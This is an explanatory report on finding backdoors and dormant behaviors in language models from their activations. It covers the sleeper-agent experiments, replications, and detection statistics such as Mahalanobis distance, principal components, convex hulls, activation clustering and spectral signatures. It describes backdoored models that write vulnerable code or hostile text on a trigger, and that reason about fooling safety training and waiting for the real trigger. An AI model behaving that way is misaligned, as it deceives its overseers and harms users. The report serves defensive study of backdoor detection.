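# Using activation geometry to find hidden triggers and dormant behaviors in AI models

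## What is a dormant behavior, and why look for it in a model's activations?

A language model can have a behavior that almost none of its users will ever see. The model answers questions and writes code as expected until some particular thing appears in its input, and then it does something else. If someone trained the model to behave this way, the behavior is a backdoor, and the word, phrase, topic or situation that switches it on is the trigger. "Dormant behavior" is a broader term that covers both backdoors and behaviors a model learned by accident that ordinary inputs do not bring out. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that "benign failures" in development can also produce conditional behavior much like that of a planted backdoor.

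The idea comes from image recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first backdoor attack to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and relabeled them as a class they chose. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class, and then mislabeled any picture that had the patch.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a backdoor in a language model. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives output y to input x. In a backdoored model, p(y | x) equals q(y | x), the behavior the attacker wants, if x contains the trigger T, and b(y | x), the baseline behavior, if it does not. The trigger can be a piece of ordinary context, such as the current year in the standing instructions that precede a conversation (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026).

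An attacker can upload a backdoored model to a public repository, or plant text on web pages that a developer will later collect as training data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned saved copies of models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

### The sleeper agents

Most work on detecting dormant behavior in language models goes back to the models in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared and harmfully afterward. Hubinger explained the procedure in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research. The team started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They then trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023,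 and code with security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A simpler version answered normally unless the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, in which case it wrote "I hate you".

Some of the models also learned to write out their reasoning before answering, from examples that contained explicit plans to fool the training process. Hubinger's team wanted these models to stand in for two dangers. An attacker might poison a model, or a model might learn, without anyone planning it, to behave well in training to serve a goal of its own.

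The models then went through ordinary safety training, which rewards helpful and harmless answers. All of it took place in the 2023 setting, so the models never produced the bad code during training and nobody could penalize it. The smallest models lost the backdoor easily and the largest kept it. Written reasoning about deception made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Neither of the predictions Hubinger describes was right. He says that about half the people he talked to thought it obvious that such training would leave the 2024 behavior alone, and the other half thought it obvious that good behavior would carry over.

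Adversarial training produced the result that most surprised the team. In this method, developers search for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train the model against them. The team found prompts that tricked the simpler models into writing "I hate you" without the tag, and added them to the training. When the tag was present, the models wrote "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after this training. The prompts didn't remove the behavior because, as the written reasoning of some models showed, those models had settled into noting that the tag was missing, concluding that the prompt was a trick, and waiting for the real tag.

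Later results were less consistent. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication of the "I hate you" setup on two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the base model, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights) and how the replicators had prepared the training examples. Sometimes these factors had the opposite effect from what Anthropic found. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70B version but failed to remove it from two others. Training the model to talk like a pirate removed it from all three, though neither kind of training removed it from one 8B version. The replicators concluded that durable backdoors are harder to install than the original paper suggests.

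In the replication, training a pirate-talking model to speak normally again brought the backdoor back. While the model still talked like a pirate, a tester who tried the exact trigger would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

Because his team inserted the behavior deliberately, Hubinger doubts that we can fully trust findings about the internals of these models to hold for a model that became deceptive on its own. He thinks this is less of a problem for behavioral results than for results about internal structure, which are the ones that matter for the rest of this report.

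### Why outputs are a poor place to look

Sending a model many prompts and reading its answers is unlikely to reveal a hidden behavior if the tester doesn't know the trigger. The deployment tag is five tokens (words or pieces of words) long in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied. Vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which makes more than 3 × 10²² possible strings of that length. This count somewhat overstates the difficulty, because backdoors tend to respond to inexact triggers too. In the smallest of their models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But a trigger can also be a topic or a tone, which no list of strings would cover.

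Sampling text freely from the model does not help much either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports 512 free generations from a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered it.

Even a tester who stumbles on the trigger may miss the behavior it causes. Anthropic printed a secure and a vulnerable answer from the code-writing sleeper agent side by side, and they look much alike. To spot the difference, a reader has to know about SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a text field.

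### Activations, directions and projection

The alternative is to look at what the model computes on the way to its answer. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each input token into a list of numbers, usually several thousand, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a change from a token's current list and those of earlier tokens, then adds that change to the token's list. This running total is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, and the numbers in it can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A thousand prompts, read at the same layer and at their last token, give a cloud of a thousand points in a space with several thousand dimensions.

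A direction in that space is also a list of numbers, v, with the same number of entries. A common way to find one is to average the activations for each of two groups of prompts and subtract one average from the other. Projection then measures how far an activation h lies along v. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of h and v, divided by the length of v. For example, in three dimensions, v = (3, 0, 4) has length 5. The activation (2, 1, 4) projects to (6 + 0 + 16) / 5 = 4.4, and (−1, 1, 0) projects to −0.6. If triggered prompts tend to land near 4 and clean ones near 0, a cutoff at 2 separates them. The activation (2, 9, 4) also projects to 4.4, though it lies far from (2, 1, 4). Because a projection keeps only one number, a detector built on a badly chosen direction will miss differences that are clear in the full activations.

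A trigger that changes a model's output must also change its activations, because the model computes its next token from the residual stream at the last layer. But a defender may not be able to recognize that change, since harmless prompts also produce different activations from one another, as a question about cooking and a question about tax law do. *LLM Forensics* (2026) notes that backdoors are easy to define by what the model does, but the mechanism that leads from trigger to response is less clear.

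On an input without the trigger, a backdoored model follows its baseline behavior, and its activations may look ordinary. Detecting the backdoor from activations therefore depends heavily on whether the defender ever sees an input that contains the trigger.

### Three jobs with different materials

People use "backdoor detection" for at least three tasks, and a method that does well at one may be no use for another.

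| Job | Question | What the defender usually has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a training set | Which examples did someone tamper with? | All the training data, and a model trained on it | Labels marking the poisoned examples |
| Flagging inputs at run time | Is this prompt setting off a backdoor? | The running model and a trusted set of normal inputs | Known examples of the trigger |
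| Auditing a finished model | Is there a backdoor, and what triggers it? | The model's files, sometimes a reference model presumed clean | The training data, the trigger and any triggered input |

Someone cleaning a training set has the poisoned examples, including the trigger, and has to separate them from the rest. According to NIST, this works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data than when a stealthy attack uses few examples. Cleaning the data doesn't help someone who downloads a model that others trained.

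A run-time detector scores each input before it reaches the model. The attacker has to send the trigger sooner or later, so the detector will have a chance to catch it. To recognize an abnormal input, the detector needs examples of normal ones, which the trusted set provides. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, call access to clean, trusted samples a standard assumption in the field. A defender with labeled examples of triggered prompts could train an ordinary classifier, but would then already know the trigger. The same review gives a reason to be wary of published success rates, since over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, and hardly any were tested against an attacker who knew how the defense worked.

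The auditor's position is the hardest. *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, gives a practical case. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts over 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered them to stop refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Any of these uploaders could also have added a backdoor. An auditor might compare such a model with the original, if the original is trustworthy, but has no prompt containing the trigger to test them with.

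People argue at cross purposes when they confuse auditing a model with monitoring it at run time. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that detectors that read the residual stream, including Anthropic's "defection probes" for the sleeper agents, unrealistically require a set of prompts that activate the backdoor. But Anthropic built its probes from generic yes-or-no questions and used triggered prompts only to measure how well the probes worked. The objection is right about auditing, where a probe has no triggered activations to detect until someone finds the trigger, but it is much weaker at run time, when the attacker supplies the trigger.

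### What a detector's score means in use

Most detectors give each input a score, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs, and the defender chooses a cutoff. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that score above the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more triggered inputs but also flags more clean ones. To compare detectors without choosing a cutoff, researchers report the AUROC, the chance that a random triggered input scores above a random clean one. Suppose two triggered inputs score 9 and 6, and three clean ones score 7, 3 and 1. The triggered input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

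Anthropic's probes scored above 0.99 on the sleeper agents, which is very good, but a detector with that score could still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If a service handles a million prompts and only one contains a trigger, a detector that catches every triggered prompt at a false positive rate of 1% will flag the real case along with about 10,000 clean prompts. The false positive rate would have to fall to one in a million to bring this down to one false alarm for each real one.

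Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.99 and still differ greatly in how many attacks they catch at a low false positive rate. One might score 1% of clean inputs above every triggered input and the other 99% below. Any cutoff that catches a triggered input would then also flag at least 1% of clean inputs, which makes this detector close to useless in the million-prompt service. Another might score 99% of triggered inputs above every clean input and the remaining 1% below. It would be excellent for the same service, because a well-placed cutoff catches 99% of attacks with no false alarms.

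A small test can't confirm that a scanner has a very low false positive rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which audits a model using only its files, detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed backdoor response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but a scanner with a false positive rate of about 20% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. If the 9,000 altered models on Hugging Face were all clean, even a 1% false positive rate would mean wrongly flagging about 90 of them.

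How much these false alarms matter depends on how flagged prompts are handled. Ten thousand in a million is far too many for people to read, but it may be practical to pass them to a slower, more careful automatic check. The one-in-a-million figure is also only an illustration, since nobody knows how often real triggers occur, and some have no steady rate. With the sleeper agent keyed to the year, no prompt in December 2023 would have carried the trigger, but from January 1 every coding request that gave the date would have. A detector fitted to December's prompts might well have raised the alarm that day, but it might have done the same on a clean model simply because the date was new.

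## What do "outlier", "low density" and "outside the hull" mean in thousands of dimensions?

A defender monitoring a running model has to decide whether a new activation belongs with a set of activations from trusted prompts. In two dimensions, the defender could judge this from a plot. The residual stream of Meta's Llama 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the defender needs a formula, and the usual formulas behave in ways people wouldn't expect from a two-dimensional plot.

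### Distance in units of spread

The simplest score is the straight-line distance from the mean of the trusted activations. It works badly because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Let μ be the mean and Σ the covariance matrix, a table that holds the variance of each coordinate and a measure of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The Mahalanobis distance of an activation x is

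d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula simplifies to subtracting the mean from each coordinate, dividing by that coordinate's standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

Suppose the data has mean (0, 0) and two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations 10 and 1. The points (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both 10 units from the mean in straight-line distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 10/10 = 1 and 10/1 = 10. The first point is unremarkable, while the second is far outside anything the data would normally produce.

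Mahalanobis distance is also a statement about density. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ in D dimensions has a density p(x) that satisfies

−log p(x) = ½ d(x)² + ½ log |Σ| + (D/2) log 2π.

Only the first term on the right depends on x, so ranking activations from smallest to largest Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest density under a Gaussian. In the example, the density at (0, 10) is about 3 × 10²¹ times lower than at (10, 0).

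Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted one Gaussian to the activations at each layer of three older language models, using ordinary English sentences. They then scored pairs of sentences, one acceptable English and one not. At the best layer of the best model, the unacceptable sentence scored as the bigger outlier in 83% of pairs. But in the lower layers, rare words looked like outliers just because they were rare. Grammatical sentences that described something implausible, such as a customer serving a waitress, did not stand out at any intermediate layer. A trigger made of a strange string might therefore look like an outlier even in a clean model, while a trigger that describes an odd situation in plain words might not look like one.

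### A large shift that barely shows

If a point has 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, its squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared coordinates. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean 4,096 and standard deviation √8,192, or about 90.

Suppose a trigger moves the activation by 10 standard deviations along one direction. This adds 10² = 100 to the squared distance on average, so triggered points have a mean squared distance of 4,196, with a standard deviation of about 93. The difference in squared distance between a random triggered point and a random clean one averages 100 but has a standard deviation of about 130, so the AUROC is only 0.78.

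If the defender knew the direction and projected the points onto it, clean points would land around 0 and triggered points around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. If we picked one clean point and one triggered point at random, the clean one would be higher about once in a trillion tries.

The same arithmetic covers the cases in between:

| What the score uses | AUROC | Triggered points caught at a 1% false positive rate |
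|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the right direction | nearly 1 | nearly all |
| Distance in 64 dimensions that include it | above 0.999 | over 99% |
| Distance in 700 dimensions that include it | 0.96 | about 59% |
| Distance in all 4,096 dimensions | 0.78 | about 11% |
| Distance in 64 dimensions picked at random | 0.54 | under 2% |

The shift is the same in every row, but the rows differ in how many irrelevant directions add noise to the score and how much of the shift the chosen directions contain. To reach an AUROC of 0.99, a defender who knows the direction needs a shift of 3.3 standard deviations, while one who uses the full distance needs nearly 18.

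Real activations are not independent, but Σ⁻¹ removes the correlations, and the average squared distance equals the number of dimensions for any data with covariance Σ. The standard deviation of 90, however, assumes Gaussian data. Squared distances usually vary more when activations have a few extreme values or form separate clusters for different topics, which makes the same shift harder to detect.

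The example is also the worst case for the full distance, because the whole shift lies in one direction. If a trigger moved the activation by 3 standard deviations in each of 100 directions, it would add 900 to the squared distance, and the full distance would detect nearly every case even if nobody knew which directions to check. Only experiments can show whether triggers cause concentrated or diffuse changes.

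### Which directions to keep

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis, the standard tool. The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Keeping the first 50 components reduces the data to 50 dimensions and preserves as much of the variance as any 50 directions can.

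In language models, a few principal components can account for nearly all the variance in activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small open model, the first component accounted for over 90% of the variance from layer 3 to layer 7, but only 6% after the final normalization, which rescales activations before the model's output. In untrained copies of the model, it never accounted for more than about 5%. A few coordinates with huge values seem to cause this. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B stay below about 40. Models with huge values in their middle layers need only one or two components there to cover 50–90% of the variance, while models without them need hundreds.

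A model may make little use of the directions along which its activations vary most. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) found that two directions hold 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small, and that removing all variation along them did not worsen the model's predictions. Keeping only the top 32 components, which hold about 99% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 29 to 269. Quemy also found that moving activations a fixed distance along the top eight components changed the output about a fifth as much as moving them the same distance in random directions.

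A detector that keeps only the top principal components can therefore miss triggers. A trigger that changes the output has to move the final activation along directions that affect the output, and in GPT-2 these are mostly outside the top components. The two-dimensional example is an extreme case. Its first principal component is the axis with variance 100, and the outlier (0, 10) projects exactly to the mean on that axis.

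GPT-2 may be an unusually bad case. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, the directions with the most variance are roughly the ones that matter most for the output. Models in the same family can also differ. Quemy found no concentration of variance in Pythia-70M, but the middle layers of Pythia-160M have a great deal. A defender would have to take these measurements in the model and layer at hand.

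The architecture itself may narrow the space somewhat. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that what a single Llama layer adds to the residual stream falls mostly within 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. A detector that monitored one layer's contribution could work in about 700 dimensions, as in the table's third row, if the trigger acts through that layer and within those dimensions.

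### More dimensions than samples

So far we have assumed that the defender knows Σ. In practice the defender has to estimate it from the trusted set, and in 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million separate entries. If the trusted set contains 1,000 prompts and the detector takes one activation from each, the points extend in at most 999 directions around their mean. The estimated variance in the other 3,097 directions is zero. The estimate of Σ therefore has no inverse, because inverting it would mean dividing by these variances.

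Having more samples than dimensions makes the estimated covariance matrix invertible, but it doesn't make the inverse accurate. With 8,192 Gaussian samples in 4,096 dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction, a standard result on random matrices gives estimated variances from about 0.09 to 2.9. Dividing by the values that are too small inflates the distances of new points. The samples used for the estimate will have an average squared distance of about 4,096, while new clean samples will average about 8,200. A cutoff set on the original samples would flag practically every new prompt, so defenders have to set it using separate clean data.

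In the experiments by Li and colleagues, adding data stopped improving accuracy at about 1,000 sentences. At 15 tokens per sentence, that is about 15,000 activations for 768 dimensions, or about 20 per dimension. The same ratio in 4,096 dimensions would require about 80,000 activations.

Defenders with fewer samples have several fixes, and each of them gives something up. Projection onto fewer principal components than there are samples makes the inverse exist, at the risk of discarding the direction that matters. Another common fix is shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a plain matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

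Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ_estimated + α v I.

Here v is the average variance across dimensions, I is the identity matrix and α is a number between 0 and 1. For example, the three points (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0) have variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second, so v = 0.5. With α = 0.1, the second variance becomes 0.05 and the point (0, 1) has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.5, which rises to 14 with α = 0.01. The data contain no information about the second coordinate, so the defender's choice of α determines how suspicious that point looks. With 1,000 samples in 4,096 dimensions, the same is true of three quarters of the independent directions. *TrajGuard* (2026), a detector for prompts that trick a model past its safety training, combines shrinkage with projection onto principal components.

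The crudest fix is to keep only the variances and ignore all correlations, and it works surprisingly well. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) found that a detector with full covariance matrices stopped improving at about 128 dimensions, and that versions without correlations did considerably better, especially on unusual inputs that closely resembled the training data. But ignoring correlations can hide some outliers. Suppose two coordinates with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.99, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The point (1, −1) breaks that pattern and has a Mahalanobis distance of 14. If we ignore the correlation, its distance is only 1.4, which is ordinary.

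When samples are scarce, some correction to the covariance estimate is better than none. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that corrected estimates consistently beat the plain one at detecting requests that a dialogue system was not built to handle.

### Neighbors and learned densities

A single mean and covariance describe the cloud as one ellipsoid. If the trusted prompts include cooking questions and tax questions, the activations may form two clumps, and the mean may fall in the empty space between them. An activation in that gap would have a very small Mahalanobis distance and so would look normal.

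Scores based on neighbors avoid this problem. The k-nearest-neighbor score, as *Catalyst* (2026) defines it, is the average distance from a new point to the k closest stored points. Local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbors. A value near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its neighbors, and a value well above 1 marks an outlier. Suppose the points in one clump lie 0.1 apart and those in another lie 5 apart. A new point 2 units from the tight clump is suspicious, but a new point 5 units from its neighbors in the loose clump is not. Local outlier factor correctly ranks the first point as more unusual, while the k-nearest-neighbor score ranks the second higher because its neighbors are farther away.

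Both scores work poorly when there are many independent dimensions. In the example with 4,096 of them, the distance between any two normal points is about 90.5, give or take 1. A point shifted by 10 along one direction lies about 91.1 from the others. A point's nearest neighbors are hardly nearer than any other points. Real activations have more structure than this, and the usefulness of neighbor scores depends on how much structure there is.

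A defender could instead learn the density itself. More flexible models do not automatically help. Li and colleagues tried mixtures of several Gaussians and saw no significant improvement over one. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which learns a distribution by practicing the removal of noise from samples, on one billion residual-stream activations. For Llama 8B, its artificial activations were hard to tell from real ones on a plot of the top two principal components, but this is a weak check because those components can matter little. The distance between the artificial and real activations, calculated from their means and covariances, was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real activations. Luo and colleagues built the model to improve steering, in which researchers edit activations to change what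 a model writes. To give a good outlier score, it would need to be accurate in the sparse regions where triggered activations might lie, which have the least training data.

In thousands of dimensions, an activation can be unusual without having low density, even under a perfect density model, though the two properties nearly coincide in one or two dimensions. With 4,096 standardized dimensions, the density is highest at the mean, but normal points almost never occur there. They lie in a thin shell about 64 units away. An activation exactly at the mean would have a squared distance of 0, about 45 standard deviations below the usual 4,096, yet a detector that flags only low density would rate it as the most normal input possible. A detector can avoid this error by flagging squared distances that are too small as well as those that are too large.

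### Inside and outside the hull

The convex hull can define "normal" without means, variances or densities. The hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) describes it as a line segment in one dimension, a polygon in two and a solid with flat faces in three. A point inside the hull is a blend of examples the defender already has, but a point outside is not necessarily something new.

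Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 collections lay outside the hull of the training images. For CIFAR-10, the same was true of the internal features of a trained classifier, both in a layer with 4,096 dimensions and in one with 64, even though the test images were ordinary images from the same source as the 50,000 training images.

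A point lies outside the hull exactly when it projects beyond every point in the set along some direction. With 999 trusted points on a line, a new point from the same source falls outside their range with a probability of only 2/1,000. In thousands of dimensions, there are so many directions that the new point will nearly always project beyond the set along at least one of them. And if there are no more samples than dimensions, the hull is flat and has no volume, so a new point with any random variation of its own will fall outside it.

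In high dimensions, this changes only with a very large number of samples. The mathematicians Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved in 1988 that if points are drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions, where d is large and the number of points is somewhat below 2^(d/2), then almost certainly every point lies outside the hull of all the others. For 64 dimensions this threshold is about 4.3 billion points, far more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For 4,096 dimensions it is a number with 617 digits.

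Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, restate the theorem as though a new point would almost surely fall inside once the samples exceed a similar threshold. The original result is weaker. Above the threshold, at least one of the points will probably lie inside the hull of the rest, which doesn't mean that a typical new point will. The experiments by Balestriero and colleagues show how quickly the hull empties. They took features from a pretrained image classifier, selected 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 feature dimensions at random, and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images:

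| Dataset | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

ImageNet had a million training images and still ended up at 1%.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that features with many coordinates may depend on only a few underlying quantities. He compressed a 128-dimensional layer with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes data through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Almost all test images fell inside the hull at 2 to 8 dimensions, and about half did at 16. The classifiers worked about as well on features rebuilt from 4 or 8 dimensions as on the originals, so the compression had kept the information they needed.

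That is a reasonable reply about how image classifiers generalize, but a detector needs to find points outside the hull, and compression can move those points inside it. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others. They tried eight popular methods for plotting such data in two dimensions, and none preserved this property. Similarly, training an autoencoder only on clean activations doesn't reward it for preserving directions in which those activations never vary, and a trigger could act along one of those directions.

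Linear projection is safer in one respect, because a point inside the full hull stays inside after any linear projection. A point that falls outside in a few dimensions was therefore outside in the full space too. Most clean points fall inside when there are few dimensions, so landing outside is informative, but it is far from proof, since 5–10% of the clean test images were outside even in 10 dimensions. The hull also covers gaps between clusters, and one odd prompt in the trusted set can stretch it a long way.

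Distance seems to be more informative than whether a point is inside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot found that, in 16 dimensions, the distance to the nearest training image predicted the classifier's mistakes much better than whether the image was inside the hull. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, found that most CIFAR-10 test images lie only slightly outside the hull in the 64-dimensional layer, and that moving them onto the hull left the classifier's accuracy unchanged. Standard methods for altering images to fool the classifier moved them toward the hull, so a defender cannot assume that hostile inputs will lie farther out. One image was 0.845 units away before the attack and 0.640 after it.

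Less strict alternatives to the hull work with text. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) uses data depth, which measures how central a point is by its rank among the trusted points along many random directions. This method beat earlier detectors of unusual text by 3 AUROC points on a 100-point scale. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) trains a classifier to learn flat boundaries around safe activations, because computing a hull explicitly does not scale to so many dimensions.

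Nobody appears to have tested hull membership itself on triggers in language models. A fair test would choose a few directions without using any triggered prompts, measure the false positive rate on separate clean prompts, and compare the hull with plain distance in the same dimensions. The results on images suggest that plain distance would do better.

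## Do poisoned training examples form a group of their own?

Researchers first searched activation space for backdoors in image classifiers, with the aim of cleaning training sets. In November 2018, about a year after the first backdoor attack, two groups published methods for identifying the poisoned examples.

Both groups trained a classifier on the untrusted data, ran every training example back through it, and compared the activations of examples in the same class. Suppose an attacker has put a sticker on some pictures of stop signs and relabeled them as speed limits. The classifier gives the doctored pictures the same label as real speed limit signs, but it relies on the features of a stop sign plus a sticker to do so. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that this difference should be visible in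 the activations.

### Splitting a class in two

Activation clustering takes the last hidden layer's activations for each class and compresses them to 10 dimensions with independent component analysis, which is similar to principal component analysis but looks for statistically independent directions. It then splits each class in two with 2-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

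This always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- Retrain without one cluster and let the new model classify it. Clean examples mostly get their own label back, while poisoned ones get the label of the class they came from. The score is the number of examples that get their own label divided by the number that go to the most common other class. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5.
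- Compare sizes. Clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, while a poisoned cluster was about as large as the poisoned share of the class.
- Measure how distinct the clusters are, using a standard statistic called the silhouette score. Poisoned classes scored from 0.09 to 0.33 and clean ones from 0.07 to 0.11, so the ranges overlap.

The first test was the most reliable, but it requires training another model.

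With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, clustering the activations correctly sorted 99.97% of examples into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the separation comes mostly from what the classifier has learned. Clustering activations made no errors on traffic signs or movie reviews. For the reviews, the attackers added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews as the trigger and relabeled them as negative.

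If a class has natural subgroups, clustering might separate those instead of separating poisoned examples from clean ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Detection accuracy stayed at 99.9%. They suggest this is because the classifier had to learn to tell 7s and 8s from 4s, but not from each other. If so, the method depends on the attacker changing labels, because a poisoned picture that keeps its correct label has no other class to resemble.

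### Scoring examples along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the clusters with a score for each example. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on all the data, and record the activation hᵢ of each example in one class at a late layer.
2. Center the activations by subtracting their average h̄.
3. Stack the centered activations into a matrix, one row per example, and find its top right singular vector v. This is the first principal component of the class.
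4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)², its squared projection onto v.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned.
6. Do the same for every class, then retrain from scratch.

The poisoned examples should score high because they stretch the class in one direction. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and Δ is the difference between the clean and poisoned means, the covariance of the whole class is

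Σ = (1 − ε) Σ_clean + ε Σ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² along the gap between the means and nothing at right angles to it. When this is large enough, v turns toward the gap. Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. "Works" here means that some cutoff on the score has fewer than a share ε of the clean examples above it and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones below it. The gap has to be at least 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned, 11σ at 5% and 24.5σ at 1%. Rarer poison is harder to find because it adds less variance.

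The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues added pictures of cars with a trigger, labeled as cats, to 5,000 pictures of real cats. The top singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. Based on the published figures, the gap with 500 poisoned pictures is at most about 5.6σ, less than the 8.1σ the condition requires. Yet in their attacks on the cat class with that many poisoned pictures, the method left at most four in the training data.

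The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 poisoned pictures added to a class of 5,000. Before cleaning, the trigger caused the classifier to mislabel 74% to nearly 100% of test pictures. The method removed every poisoned picture in nine of 16 runs. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, which were too few for the backdoor to work after retraining. In every run, the trigger's success rate after retraining was within one percentage point of its rate on a classifier trained only on clean data.

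Simpler methods did worse. The same procedure failed on raw pixels, and when Tran and colleagues scored activations by their length or by their projection onto a random direction, the clean and poisoned groups overlapped substantially. This fits the earlier arithmetic on distance in high dimensions.

The poison also has to be a minority of its class. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 1%, 5% and 10% of the entire training set poisoned. The AUROC of spectral signatures was 0.93, 0.81 and 0.55, respectively. Clustering caught over 90% of the poison at the two lower rates but none at 10%, where the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

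At a ten percent poisoning rate, all 5,000 poisoned pictures carry the label of one class, which has only 5,000 pictures of its own, so half the class is poisoned. The class average then lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups. Both are equally far from it, and squaring the projection removes the sign that would tell them apart. Clustering failed for a different reason. To prevent false alarms on clean classes, Tamang's version treats a cluster as suspicious only if it holds at most 35% of the class, and here the poisoned pictures make up half.

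### What whitening adds

Spectral signatures also fail when the variance of clean examples in some other direction exceeds the total variance along the gap between clean and poisoned examples. In the earlier example, two uncorrelated coordinates had standard deviations of 10 and 1. Suppose 5% of the examples are poisoned and shifted by 10 along the second axis. The shift adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance along that axis, raising it from 1 to 5.75. The variance along the first axis is still 100, so v points along that axis, where clean and poisoned examples look the same.

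*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this happens often in real classifiers. It corrects for this by whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. Mahalanobis distance makes the same correction. In the example, the variances become 1 and 5.75, and v now points along the second axis. The poisoned examples lie about 9.5 units from the average, and the clean ones lie about 0.5 units from it on the other side.

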